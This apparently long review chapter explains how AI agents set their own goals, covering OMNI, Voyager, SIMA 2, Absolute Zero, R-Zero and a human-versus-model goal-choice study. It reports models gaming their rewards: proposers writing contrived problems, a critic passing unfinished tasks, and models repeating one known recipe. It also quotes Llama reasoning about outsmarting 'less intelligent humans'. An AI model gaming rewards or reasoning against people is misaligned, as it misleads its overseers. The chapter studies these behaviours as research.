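When learning progress is the drive, a designer can work out in advance how the system will treat a new kind of goal. For example, anyone with the formula can prove that the coin flip in the previous examples will show no real progress, however the agent practises. OMNI's designers cannot do this for "interesting". They choose the language model and write the prompt, and both stay fixed while the agent learns, but the standard for judging tasks is spread over the model's weights. The designers have to query the model to find out whether a task is interesting by that standard.

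The standard of interest was deliberately left implicit. Faldor and colleagues call human notions of interest "ineffable", and an implicit standard is attractive if agents tend to exploit every explicit one. But the judge is hard to predict, since testing it on a thousand tasks doesn't guarantee its verdict on the next one. Replacing the language model with a newer version may also change what the system pursues, even if the prompt stays the same. And an implicit standard can still be exploited, since a generator that learned which descriptions the judge rates highly could produce impressive wording for dull tasks. OMNI-EPIC limits this risk because its generator isn't trained on the verdicts.

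The model's judgments can change even though the model is fixed, because its input includes a record of what the agent has done. It may rate collecting wood as interesting for a beginner and boring once the agent has done it, but the way it weighs that record can't change. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that learning procedures designed by people and then left unchanged tend to fit an agent less well as it improves, for instance when its ability to solve problems outgrows its ability to check the solutions. Faldor and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that the model might generalise well beyond human data if it has access to a growing archive of discoveries, though they don't test this. Because the model learned what is interesting from human writing, its hardest case would be an agent that had gone beyond anything people write about.

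### Comparing human and model ratings

All of this assumes that language models' judgments of what is interesting roughly match people's. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that researchers had adopted this assumption without directly comparing the goals that models and people select. Ratings of interest are easier to compare than choices of goals. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings for mathematical problems.

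Sixty-three people with college-level mathematics each thought about ten problems for at least a minute apiece, then rated how interesting and how difficult each one was from 0 to 100. The problems came from a set of 18, most of them taken or adapted from American school competitions. Twelve language models rated the same problems, typically 20 times each.

The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings from problem to problem. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, one half's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, so the best models predicted people's averages about as well as other people did. The set of problems was small, though, and it included a deliberately dull one, "What is 28 + 13?", which makes agreement look stronger because nearly everyone finds it boring.

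The models tied interest to difficulty more closely than people did. For a typical person, differences in difficulty accounted for 47% of the variation in interest. The figure was 90% or more for the models trained to reason at length before answering, and above 80% for most of the others. Many of these models largely equated interesting problems with hard ones. This matters for OMNI because learning progress already covers difficulty, and the judge is supposed to add something else.

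Averages also hide disagreement. If half the people rate a problem 20 and the other half 80, a model that always answers 50 has the right average but matches nobody. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, the ratings in one group would have to move to reproduce the spread of another. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points. The distance from the human ratings was 12.4 for Mistral 7B, a small model that came closest to people, 21.2 for GPT-5 and 21.9 for o3, another OpenAI reasoning model. Greater mathematical ability didn't bring a more human range of interests. Pooling the answers of three Mistral models and o3 reduced the distance to 9.1, while pooling GPT-5 with o3 left it at 20.6. A designer who wanted agents with varied tastes could use a panel of different models as judges, but would have to choose the models carefully.

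The reasons differed as well. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much factors such as a simple and elegant statement contribute to making a problem interesting. For each factor, their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important". Most models gave only one or two different answers in 50 attempts.

OMNI-EPIC's judge has to assess tasks that a language model wrote, and models agreed with people much less about problems written this way. The researchers had three models write 90 competition problems, divided them into five batches and removed the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants, who didn't know that language models had written the problems, rated problems from two of the batches. The participants found many of the problems interesting, with an average rating of about 60 for each model's problems.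 But even the best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's, which accounts for about 11% of the variation and is not statistically significant. Models that had agreed with people about human-written problems were no better than others at judging these.

Neither comparison tests exactly the judgement that OMNI needs, which is how interesting a minor variation is once the original has been solved. Mishra and colleagues included variants of the same problem, for example with larger numbers or an extra step, but each person saw either the original or the variant, not both.

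A repeated series of choices comes closer to that. Picbreeder was a website where people evolved pictures by picking the ones they liked and letting the program produce variations. Stanley, one of OMNI's designers, helped create it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the exercise with models that can process images in place of people, and the results clearly differed from what people had produced. To look for the causes, the researchers added random noise to the models' choices, made the models differ from one another, and gave them a memory of their earlier picks.

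## Voyager and its goals in Minecraft

Minecraft has no fixed storyline or final objective, so players decide what to do. In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues left this decision to GPT-4. Their agent, Voyager, chooses a task, writes a program to carry it out, judges whether the program worked and chooses another task. Its drive is a sentence in a prompt stating that the ultimate goal is to "discover as many diverse things as possible".

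GPT-4 receives a text description of the agent's situation, not images of the game. It acts by writing JavaScript for Mineflayer, a library of commands that control a Minecraft character. A single command can make the character walk to a block of stone and mine it, so Voyager has to work out what to do and in what order, but not how to move.

### What the prompt contains

The sentence about diverse things goes on to name two more aims, which are to accomplish many diverse tasks and to become the best Minecraft player in the world. The prompt then sets eight conditions for GPT-4's choice of the next task:

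- Act as a mentor and base the task on the player's current learning progress.
- Be specific about what to collect, craft or kill.
- Name a single task in a short format, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]".
- Don't choose anything too hard for the player's present resources and skills.
- Choose something novel and interesting, look for rare resources, and upgrade tools and equipment.
- Repeat a task only if a harder one requires more resources.
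- Never build or dig a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to keep exploring.
- Avoid tasks that the player's status can't confirm, which rules out all placing, building, planting and trading.

The conditions about difficulty, progress and interest resemble the drives of Goal GAN, CURIOUS and OMNI, but Voyager does not calculate a success rate or learning progress. GPT-4 has to infer what would be new and what would be too hard from lists of completed and failed tasks.

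The last condition limits goals to those the success test can check. Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, when people judged its work by eye or broke the project into steps. But GPT-4's text input doesn't show whether a wall is straight, so Wang and colleagues excluded building from the curriculum. In practice, Voyager therefore discovers diverse things mostly by collecting and crafting items and killing creatures.

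### From a proposed task to a stored skill

GPT-4 receives the agent's inventory, equipment, surroundings and position, along with the two lists of earlier tasks. It reasons about the agent's progress before proposing a task.

Wang and colleagues show excerpts from one task, crafting a stone shovel. A separate call to GPT-4 writes a program for the task. When the first program ran, the game log showed that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. GPT-4 then revised the program to count the sticks first. If there are too few, the new version checks for planks, mines an acacia log if necessary, and makes the planks and sticks before crafting the shovel. If a program fails to run, GPT-4 receives the error message. After one such error, it replaced an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, with a wooden axe.

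After each attempt, another call to GPT-4, the critic, compares the task with the agent's state. For the shovel task, it checks whether the inventory now contains a shovel. If the attempt failed, the critic suggests what to do differently, and GPT-4 writes another version of the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the system records a failure and asks for a new task, although it can return to the old one later.

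If the critic accepts the result, the system adds the program to the skill library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a short description of the program, which the system converts into a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. For a new task, the system searches the library for the five most relevant programs and shows them to GPT-4, which can call them from the new program. The published skill for smelting iron, for instance, calls an earlier skill for making a furnace if the agent doesn't have one. In a test of 309 searches, the right skill was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

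Voyager adds a program to its library after one success, which is much weaker evidence of competence than the hundreds of tests in CURIOUS. The published skill for making planks mines a log if the inventory contains none, but it never updates its record of which wood it has, so it would then try to craft planks of an undefined type and fail. The critic can also approve tasks that the agent hasn't completed. An example in its prompt treats a full hunger bar as proof that the agent has eaten, so an agent that started with a full bar would pass without eating anything. Wang and colleagues report the opposite error, in which the critic failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

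### Comparison with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT

No other language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, so the researchers adapted three designed for text tasks. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion adds reflection on mistakes, and AutoGPT breaks a large goal into smaller ones. Each agent was run three times, with 160 rounds of prompting per run.

Voyager collected 63 different items per run on average. AutoGPT averaged 19, Reflexion collected five in every run, and ReAct never collected more than four. Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents and crossed more kinds of terrain.

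The researchers also timed progress through the technology tree, the sequence in which better tools give access to better materials. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to make its first tool of each kind.

| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
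| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |

By these averages, Voyager obtained wooden tools 15.3 times as fast as AutoGPT and iron tools 6.4 times as fast. However, AutoGPT's times varied widely, and the list of items from one of its runs contains no tools. A single slow run probably accounts for much of the difference.

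The other agents used the same model as Voyager and had nearly the same drive, an instruction to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Voyager's advantage must therefore come mostly from its other components. AutoGPT, for example, had no critic and counted a subgoal as complete whenever its code ran without an error.

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, put it in a new world and asked it to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three attempts, taking about 19 rounds on average. ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT completed none within 50 rounds. Voyager without its library still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed about 30 rounds, so the stored skills mainly saved time. AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 attempts when given Voyager's library. People chose the four tasks and GPT-4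 only divided them into steps, so this test measures how useful Voyager's learned skills were, not its choice of goals.

### Removing the curriculum and the critic

To test the curriculum, the researchers replaced it with random choices from 101 items that Voyager had obtained in its own runs. The number of items the agent obtained fell by 93%, to about four. With random choices, the agent may be assigned a diamond sword before it has a wooden pickaxe, and four rounds of programming are rarely enough to make one from that starting point.

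A curriculum written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. Its ten tasks began with mining three logs and ended with mining a diamond. Wang and colleagues conclude that a manual curriculum requires expertise and can't respond to the agent's situation. Both points are reasonable, but the comparison was hardly fair. The tasks were a short route to a diamond, but Wang and colleagues scored them on how many different items the agent obtained, and an expert who wanted variety would have chosen different tasks.

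Neither experiment isolates the effect of the drive, because the researchers never removed or replaced only the sentence about diverse things in the curriculum prompt. The results show that a sensible order of tasks is essential, but GPT-4 might have produced much the same order if the researchers had prompted it only to become a good player.

Removing the critic reduced the number of items Voyager obtained by 73%, more than removing any other kind of feedback, because without it Voyager has no way to decide whether to retry a task or move on. Without the skill library, Voyager did well at first and then levelled off. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, Voyager obtained only about 11 items even though GPT-4 still chose the tasks and judged the results, so good goals helped little without the code to reach them.

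### Following an instruction without training on it

Voyager doesn't change any network's weights, so everything it learns is in its skill library and its lists of tasks. GPT-4 proposes new and varied tasks because OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and Voyager's prompt includes an instruction to seek novelty.

Goal GAN trains its goal generator to correct it when its goals are too easy. Voyager has no such correction. If GPT-4 proposes a dull task, the next prompt differs only by one more entry in a list. A designer can change Voyager's drive by editing a sentence in the prompt, but the drive works only as well as the model follows that sentence. Voyager performed about equally well with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, but those versions were closely related.

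More recent work suggests that agents vary in how well they follow instructions to explore. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, placed language-model agents in a simulated household, the ScienceWorld game and a text game about crafting. They gave the agents no task and told them to explore freely for up to 100 steps. They then scored each agent by the share of listed checkpoints it had discovered, such as locations, important objects and possible interactions. Many open-source models did badly, including some already trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. They stopped early, saw only a small part of the environment or kept returning to the same few states. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* reports a similar problem in a small model with access to files and no assigned task. After its prompt encouraged it to explore, the model often read the same files repeatedly.

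Ye and colleagues then used the share of checkpoints as a reward, alternating this training with training on ordinary tasks. The agents explored more widely, and what they found helped them with later tasks. The model had now learned the drive to explore from reward, so the drive no longer depended entirely on the wording of a prompt. But the training required a list of what was worth discovering in each environment, which Voyager's designers never had to write.

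### How much comes from text about Minecraft

GPT-4 learned from internet text, which includes an enormous amount of writing about Minecraft, and Wang and colleagues openly rely on this. To give GPT-4 more context, they had GPT-3.5 ask itself questions about the game and answer them. GPT-3.5 could consult a wiki, but they considered this optional because the model already understood the game well. One sample question in its prompt is what to do after crafting a wooden pickaxe, which a beginner's guide would cover.

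Voyager's three runs crossed terrain ranging from desert to snowy plains, yet in the published lists, 30 of the roughly 63 items per run were the same in all three. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since a player can't mine iron without first making a stone pickaxe. However, the shared items also include a full set of iron armour, which the agent doesn't need to reach diamonds. GPT-4 may have learned from players' writing that armour comes next, but the prompt also tells it to upgrade equipment.

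The designers also influenced the order of tasks in less obvious ways. At the start of a run, the prompt lists only basic items such as logs, sticks and pickaxes, and omits most of the agent's situation. It adds nearby creatures after five completed tasks, the full inventory after seven, and health, hunger and the time of day after 15. Wang and colleagues chose this schedule so that the agent would begin with basic skills. They also supplied a suitable first goal in the prompt, whose sample answer for an empty inventory is to obtain a log. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up on adding visual information, describes the original curriculum prompt as focused on collecting resources from wood to diamond.

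GPT-4 sometimes proposed crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the game at the time, so it was not simply reciting a guide. It had probably extended the pattern of iron and golden equipment to another metal, much as IMAGINE formed "grow red lamp" from sentences about animals. The curriculum can also adapt to the agent's surroundings. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. A model that knows the game can choose this order without having read about that particular desert.

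Researchers could test how much Voyager depends on GPT-4's memory of Minecraft by changing the recipes or renaming the materials and checking whether GPT-4 still proposes goals in a workable order. Wang and colleagues did not try this. Their results show that GPT-4 can turn its knowledge of Minecraft into a good curriculum, but provide little evidence about what it would do in a game nobody had written about.

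### SIMA 2 and training on self-set tasks

A model has less text to draw on when a game is newer. This was one reason the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, tested their agent in ASKA, a Viking survival game that had been available only since June 2024. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini, the company's family of language models. Unlike Voyager, it watches the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The researchers trained it mainly on recordings of people playing other games.

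Such an agent can know about a game without being able to play it. Even with careful prompting, Gemini Pro without this training succeeded on only 7% of tasks in the training games. After training, SIMA 2 could apply some of Gemini's knowledge to games it had never played. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, which was not built on Gemini.

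To let SIMA 2 improve without more human recordings, the team used two more Gemini models. One, the task setter, proposes a task the agent can probably do, based on the current situation. The other scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completion and for avoiding unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. Unlike Voyager, whose weights never change, SIMA 2 then updates its weights by training on its own scored attempts.

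The first experiment in ASKA used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and extinguishing a campfire, instead of the task setter. SIMA 2 initially succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed the threshold on all of them and scored higher on average than people who had played the game for several hours. However, the model that graded the final performance had also supplied the training signal, so some of the gain could come from behaviour that this model overrates.

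In the second experiment, the task setter chose the tasks. It was prompted to concentrate on skills that matter for progress in the game, including gathering resources, crafting, using menus and building. It could also identify low-scoring skills and assign more practice on them. For example, ASKA's crafting menu was unlike those in the training games, and SIMA 2 learned to use it only after the task setter had focused on it. In a test, people instructed the trained agent step by step through the game's technology tree. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is stronger evidence of learning than the scores, because the shelter exists in the game regardless of how the scoring model rates it.

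SIMA 2 learns from its own experience, but its drive works the same way as Voyager's. The task setter favours progress in the game because it is prompted to. Training changes only the agent that carries out the tasks, and rewards it for doing them well regardless of who or what chose them. The SIMA Team mention that the task setter could also track the agent's performance and choose tasks likely to bring learning progress, but they don't report how much this would add.

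The team also trained SIMA 2 in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive environments from a text description or an image. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. The SIMA Team suggest that an agent in this set-up could keep inventing and learning new tasks endlessly. The tasks in this experiment mostly involved finding the way to something, so the goals varied much less than the worlds.

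## Absolute Zero and R-Zero, models that set their own problems

SIMA 2 improves by practising tasks that another model sets, but the model that sets them never learns from the results. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the goal setter as well. A single language model writes small programming problems and tries to solve them, receiving one reward for writing good problems and another for solving them. Each problem is a goal, a Python interpreter provides the success test, and the drive is the reward for writing problems. The training uses no problems written by people.

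### Three kinds of problem

Every problem starts from a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, the input is 3 and the output is 7. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing:

- Deduction: given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
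- Induction: given several inputs with their outputs and a short message about the function, write the program. Further pairs, which the solver doesn't see, test its answer.

To propose a deduction or abduction problem, the model looks at six earlier problems and writes a different program and an input for it. The interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the model can set a problem without knowing the answer. The system rejects programs that crash, use forbidden modules or return different outputs when run twice. For an induction problem, the model takes one of its existing programs and writes new inputs and the message. The process starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

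### How the rewards work

The solver attempts each proposed problem eight times. If $\hat{s}$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{s} = 0 \text{ or } \hat{s} = 1, \\ 1 - \hat{s} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues describe the model as maximising its own learning progress, but this formula doesn't measure progress. It is closer to Goal GAN's rule of intermediate difficulty, but favours the harder problems in that range.

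Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics questions, without an interpreter to supply the answers. They trained two copies of the same model separately, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

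$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The reward peaks at one half because the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome, $p(1-p)$, is largest there. In the analysis Huang and colleagues rely on, this variance sets a minimum for how far the solver still is from an optimal one.

The table compares the two rewards for eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's penalty.

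| Attempts counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

In Absolute Zero, the reward for a problem solved in one of eight attempts is seven times the reward for one solved in seven of eight, while R-Zero gives both the same reward. The rows also mean different things in the two systems. In R-Zero, "1 of 8" means that the solver gave eight different answers, so no answer wins the vote.

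Absolute Zero's preference for hard problems is weaker than the table suggests, because a very hard problem often produces no success at all. If the true solve rate is $s$, all eight attempts fail with probability $(1-s)^8$, and the average reward is

$$(1-s) - (1-s)^8.$$

This comes to 0.53 for a true solve rate of 1/8 and 0.50 for 4/8. It peaks at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time.

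Neither reward distinguishes useful problems from ones the solver can only guess. If a program returns yes or no after a calculation too long for the solver to follow, the solver will guess right about half the time, as with the coin flip among the agent's four goals. The check for random outputs doesn't catch this, because the program is deterministic.

### Gains over the starting models

Both groups trained several models from the Qwen family and some based on Llama. The number in each model's name gives its size in billions of parameters. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores over three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, while the R-Zero figures are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, so the two systems' scores are not comparable.

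| System | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama-3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 4B | 42.6 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3 8B | 48.6 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker 8B | 36.4 | 38.5 |

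Absolute Zero trains only on code, but it improved mathematics more than coding. The 7B coder model rose from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding. Its overall average was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. However, that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5 7B. Starting from the same version, Absolute Zero averaged 46.8 overall, 1.8 points below that model. Huang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training Qwen3 4B on human-labelled data. The model then averaged 50.6 in mathematics, only slightly better than with R-Zero.

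Much of the gain doesn't depend on training the proposer, evidently because a capable model can already write useful problems. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the general 7B model to write problems but trained it only to solve them, its score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, about 80% of the full improvement. Removing the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more than leaving the proposer untrained did, by about three points. In R-Zero, questions from an untrained challenger produced about a third of the mathematics gain for Qwen3 4B and two thirds for Qwen3 8B.

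### Why R-Zero stops improving

R-Zero's gains don't last. In one series of tests, the 4B model scored 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first three rounds, then fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6B model peaked after one round. Larger models took longer to decline, but all eventually got worse.

The estimated answers also became less reliable. Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and found that the solver's majority vote was right for 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini as the reference, accuracy on another sample fell from 71% in the first round to 49% in the third and 42% in the fourth.

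R-Zero's drive makes its success test less reliable, because the challenger earns the most reward when the solver's answers are evenly split, and a divided vote is weak evidence of the right answer. Before training the solver, the system drops questions where the most common answer appears fewer than three or more than seven times out of ten. This removes both the least and the most reliable votes. Among the questions that remain, the most common answer can still be wrong. If half the answers are 12 but the correct answer is 15, training will teach the solver to answer 12.

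Wrong labels can't explain the whole decline. The 0.6B model started getting worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its biases. When they used one shared model for both roles, it peaked after the first round and its labels were less accurate throughout.

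*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports an argument that self-play collapses by default unless the system controls what enters the training set and ties its rewards to something real. Absolute Zero's interpreter provides that tie, but R-Zero's vote does not.

### A proposer that learns to exploit its reward

A reliable checker still can't ensure that a problem is worth solving. A language model can make a problem harder just by adding tedious arithmetic or misleading comments. In Absolute Zero and R-Zero, if a kind of problem earns a high reward for any reason, training makes it more common, whereas a poor goal from the language model in LMA3 or Voyager doesn't make similar goals more likely through training. Alice, the policy that set tasks for Bob in asymmetric self-play, also learned from a reward, but she could set only tasks she had carried out herself.

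A complicated problem can have little substance, as in one abduction problem that Zhao and colleagues printed. According to its comments, the program reconstructs a matrix from a jumbled list through a special pattern. But the code uses only the list's length, not its values, so any list of 20 elements produces the required output. A solver that trusted the comments could fail. One example can't show how common such problems were, but the reward doesn't discourage them.

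*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence by running self-play for much longer than usual. Its solver proves theorems in Lean, a language whose compiler checks each proof. For every theorem the solver can't yet prove, a second model, the conjecturer, writes a related but easier one. The conjecturer's reward for difficulty is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is $1-\hat{s}$, as in Absolute Zero.

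With this reward alone, the conjecturer drifted towards long, artificial statements. By the end, over 80% of its theorems had conclusions joined by "or", far more than in the original set, and they did little to help the solver with its targets. Bailey and colleagues prevented this drift by multiplying the reward by a score from a third model, the guide, which rates how relevant and how clearly stated each theorem is. They estimated that the solver's eventual success rate would be 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

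The guide relied on human judgement. Bailey and colleagues read the problems generated in a long test run, identified flaws and wrote instructions telling the guide to mark them down. Their system also works towards 3,323 theorems it did not choose. But freezing the conjecturer instead of training it didn't work well, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the conjecturer produced. Training the proposer may have seemed unimportant in Absolute Zero partly because the runs were short.

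### Is the model learning anything new?

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used Absolute Zero's code to train the 3B and 7B coder models, then compared the trained and starting models on the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the starting models overtook them when $k$ was large, though by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. Self-play seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give correct answers they could already find occasionally.

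Chae and colleagues also tried R-Zero's reward in Absolute Zero, and it lowered accuracy by 2%, so the best target difficulty seems to depend on the rest of the system. In their runs, the model's answers became less varied as training continued, which leaves less room for discovery.

They argue that such training can't reach solutions that have zero probability under the starting model. This is true in theory, but in practice a solution with a tiny probability can also be out of reach. The solver in Bailey and colleagues' experiment proved more theorems than repeated sampling did, so a well-chosen sequence of problems can make some of these solutions reachable.

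### The passage about outsmarting humans

During training, Llama-3.1 8B produced some reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning. In the passage they published, from step 132, the model plans an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" to keep machine learning models guessing. It writes that the aim is "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight.

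Most of the passage follows from the proposer's prompt and reward. The proposer is told to write a program whose output is hard to predict. It is also told that a "test subject" will have to work it out and that the exercise is an IQ test. It earns more reward for problems the solver usually fails. But nothing in the prompt or reward refers to less intelligent humans, so the model added that part itself.

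The passage is weak evidence that training gave the model a goal of defeating people. It led only to a programming puzzle, and Zhao and colleagues reported such reasoning only for the Llama model. They also didn't compare how often it appeared before and after training, so the wording may come from the starting model. The passage does show that a designer can't foresee everything a model will write while pursuing a simple reward. A check that only runs the resulting program would miss any warning signs in the reasoning.

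### Later systems and what they still need

Researchers have since extended the method to other kinds of problems. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching for information, and *LongZero* (2026) trains models to reason over long texts. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a coder that draws the images for visual problems. Huang and colleagues regarded creative writing and dialogue as difficult because they have no clear right answers. *G-Zero* (2026) addresses such open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver.

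Some designers also apply the older rule of intermediate difficulty after the problems have been written. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a proposer writes an optimisation problem and a story that describes it, and the solver must recover the problem from the story. The system discards any problem that the solver gets right in all eight attempts or in none, and samples the hard ones among the rest most often.

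In Absolute Zero, the model invented the programs, inputs and messages, while the designers supplied the domain, the three problem types and the checker. The designers also tried a fourth type, predicting which error a faulty program would raise, but saw no noticeable improvement. The model could not have added this type itself. R-Zero's designers asked for mathematics questions and used a vote among answers to decide which was correct. When they dropped the restriction to mathematics, the 8B model improved slightly on most benchmarks, but they kept the vote as the test of success.

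Abduction problems leave the proposer the most room for invention, because each new program determines which inputs count as correct. The proposer therefore writes part of the success test along with the goal. The designers fixed only the last step, in which the interpreter runs the program and compares the two outputs.

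## Which goals language models and people choose when left free

OMNI, Voyager and SIMA 2 rely on a language model to pick goals that a person would find worth pursuing. People and models partly agree in their ratings of how interesting a problem is, but rating a goal is different from choosing it, practising it and deciding when to move on. Molinaro and colleagues compared people and models on all three steps in a game where the player chooses the goals.

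### A potion game with six goals

The human data came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024), in which 175 undergraduates played apprentice alchemists. On each turn, a player picks one of six potions and then adds ingredients to a cauldron one at a time. The flask fills only if the ingredients and their order are both right. Four of the potions need two of the four ingredients, so each has 12 possible recipes. The other two need all four, which can go in 24 orders. Recipes never change, so a player who remembers failed attempts can solve any potion by elimination.

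The players first attempted each potion twice, as instructed. They then chose which potions to brew for six blocks of 24 turns, with no reward offered for learning the recipes. In a surprise test afterward, they attempted each potion four times without feedback. Without the test, a player who brewed one familiar potion in all 144 turns would look like a perfect learner.

Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text for the 2026 comparison and ran it 50 times with each of five models. Four were general-purpose (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The fifth, Centaur, is a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Every prompt explained the rules and included all earlier turns, but didn't tell the model to learn all the potions.

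The main measure of variety is goal entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{g=1}^{6} p_g \ln p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of free turns a player spent on potion $g$. A player who always chose the same potion would score 0, and one who chose all six equally often would score $\ln 6 = 1.79$. An entropy of 1.67 means as much variety as about 5.3 equally popular potions ($e^{1.67}$), and 0.12 as much as about 1.1.

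The table shows the averages. All columns except entropy are proportions.

| Player | Correct in free phase | Correct in test | Goal entropy | Repeated previous goal | Chose a two-ingredient potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
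| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1.41 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

### How people and models played

Many people stayed with one potion until they had solved it and then moved to another. Once they knew all the recipes, some went through the potions in cycles, as if rehearsing. Participants were less accurate in the free phase than in the test because the free phase included the failed attempts it took to find the recipes. They chose the harder potions slightly more often than they would have at random, when 67% of their choices would have been two-ingredient potions.

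GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe that worked and kept using it. GPT-5's median accuracy was 1.00 in the free phase and 0.17 in the test, the score expected from a player who knew one potion out of six. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. The term is debatable, because the prompt presented a game about creating potions and GPT-5 created many. Still, most people used the free phase to learn, though nobody rewarded them for it. A group of eight students, however, played somewhat like GPT-5, returning to a few potions they could make. Their accuracy fell from 0.67 in the free phase to 0.46 in the test.

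Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck with one potion, but usually without solving it. In at least half of its runs, it brewed nothing correctly during the entire free phase. No potion has more than 24 possible recipes, so a run that spent 144 turns on one potion without success must have repeated failed recipes, even though the prompt listed them. Its answers were in the right format. Claude's accuracy rose to 0.45 when acrobatic moves replaced the potions in a game with the same structure. It was 0.17 when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients. Claude hardly varied its goals in any of these versions.

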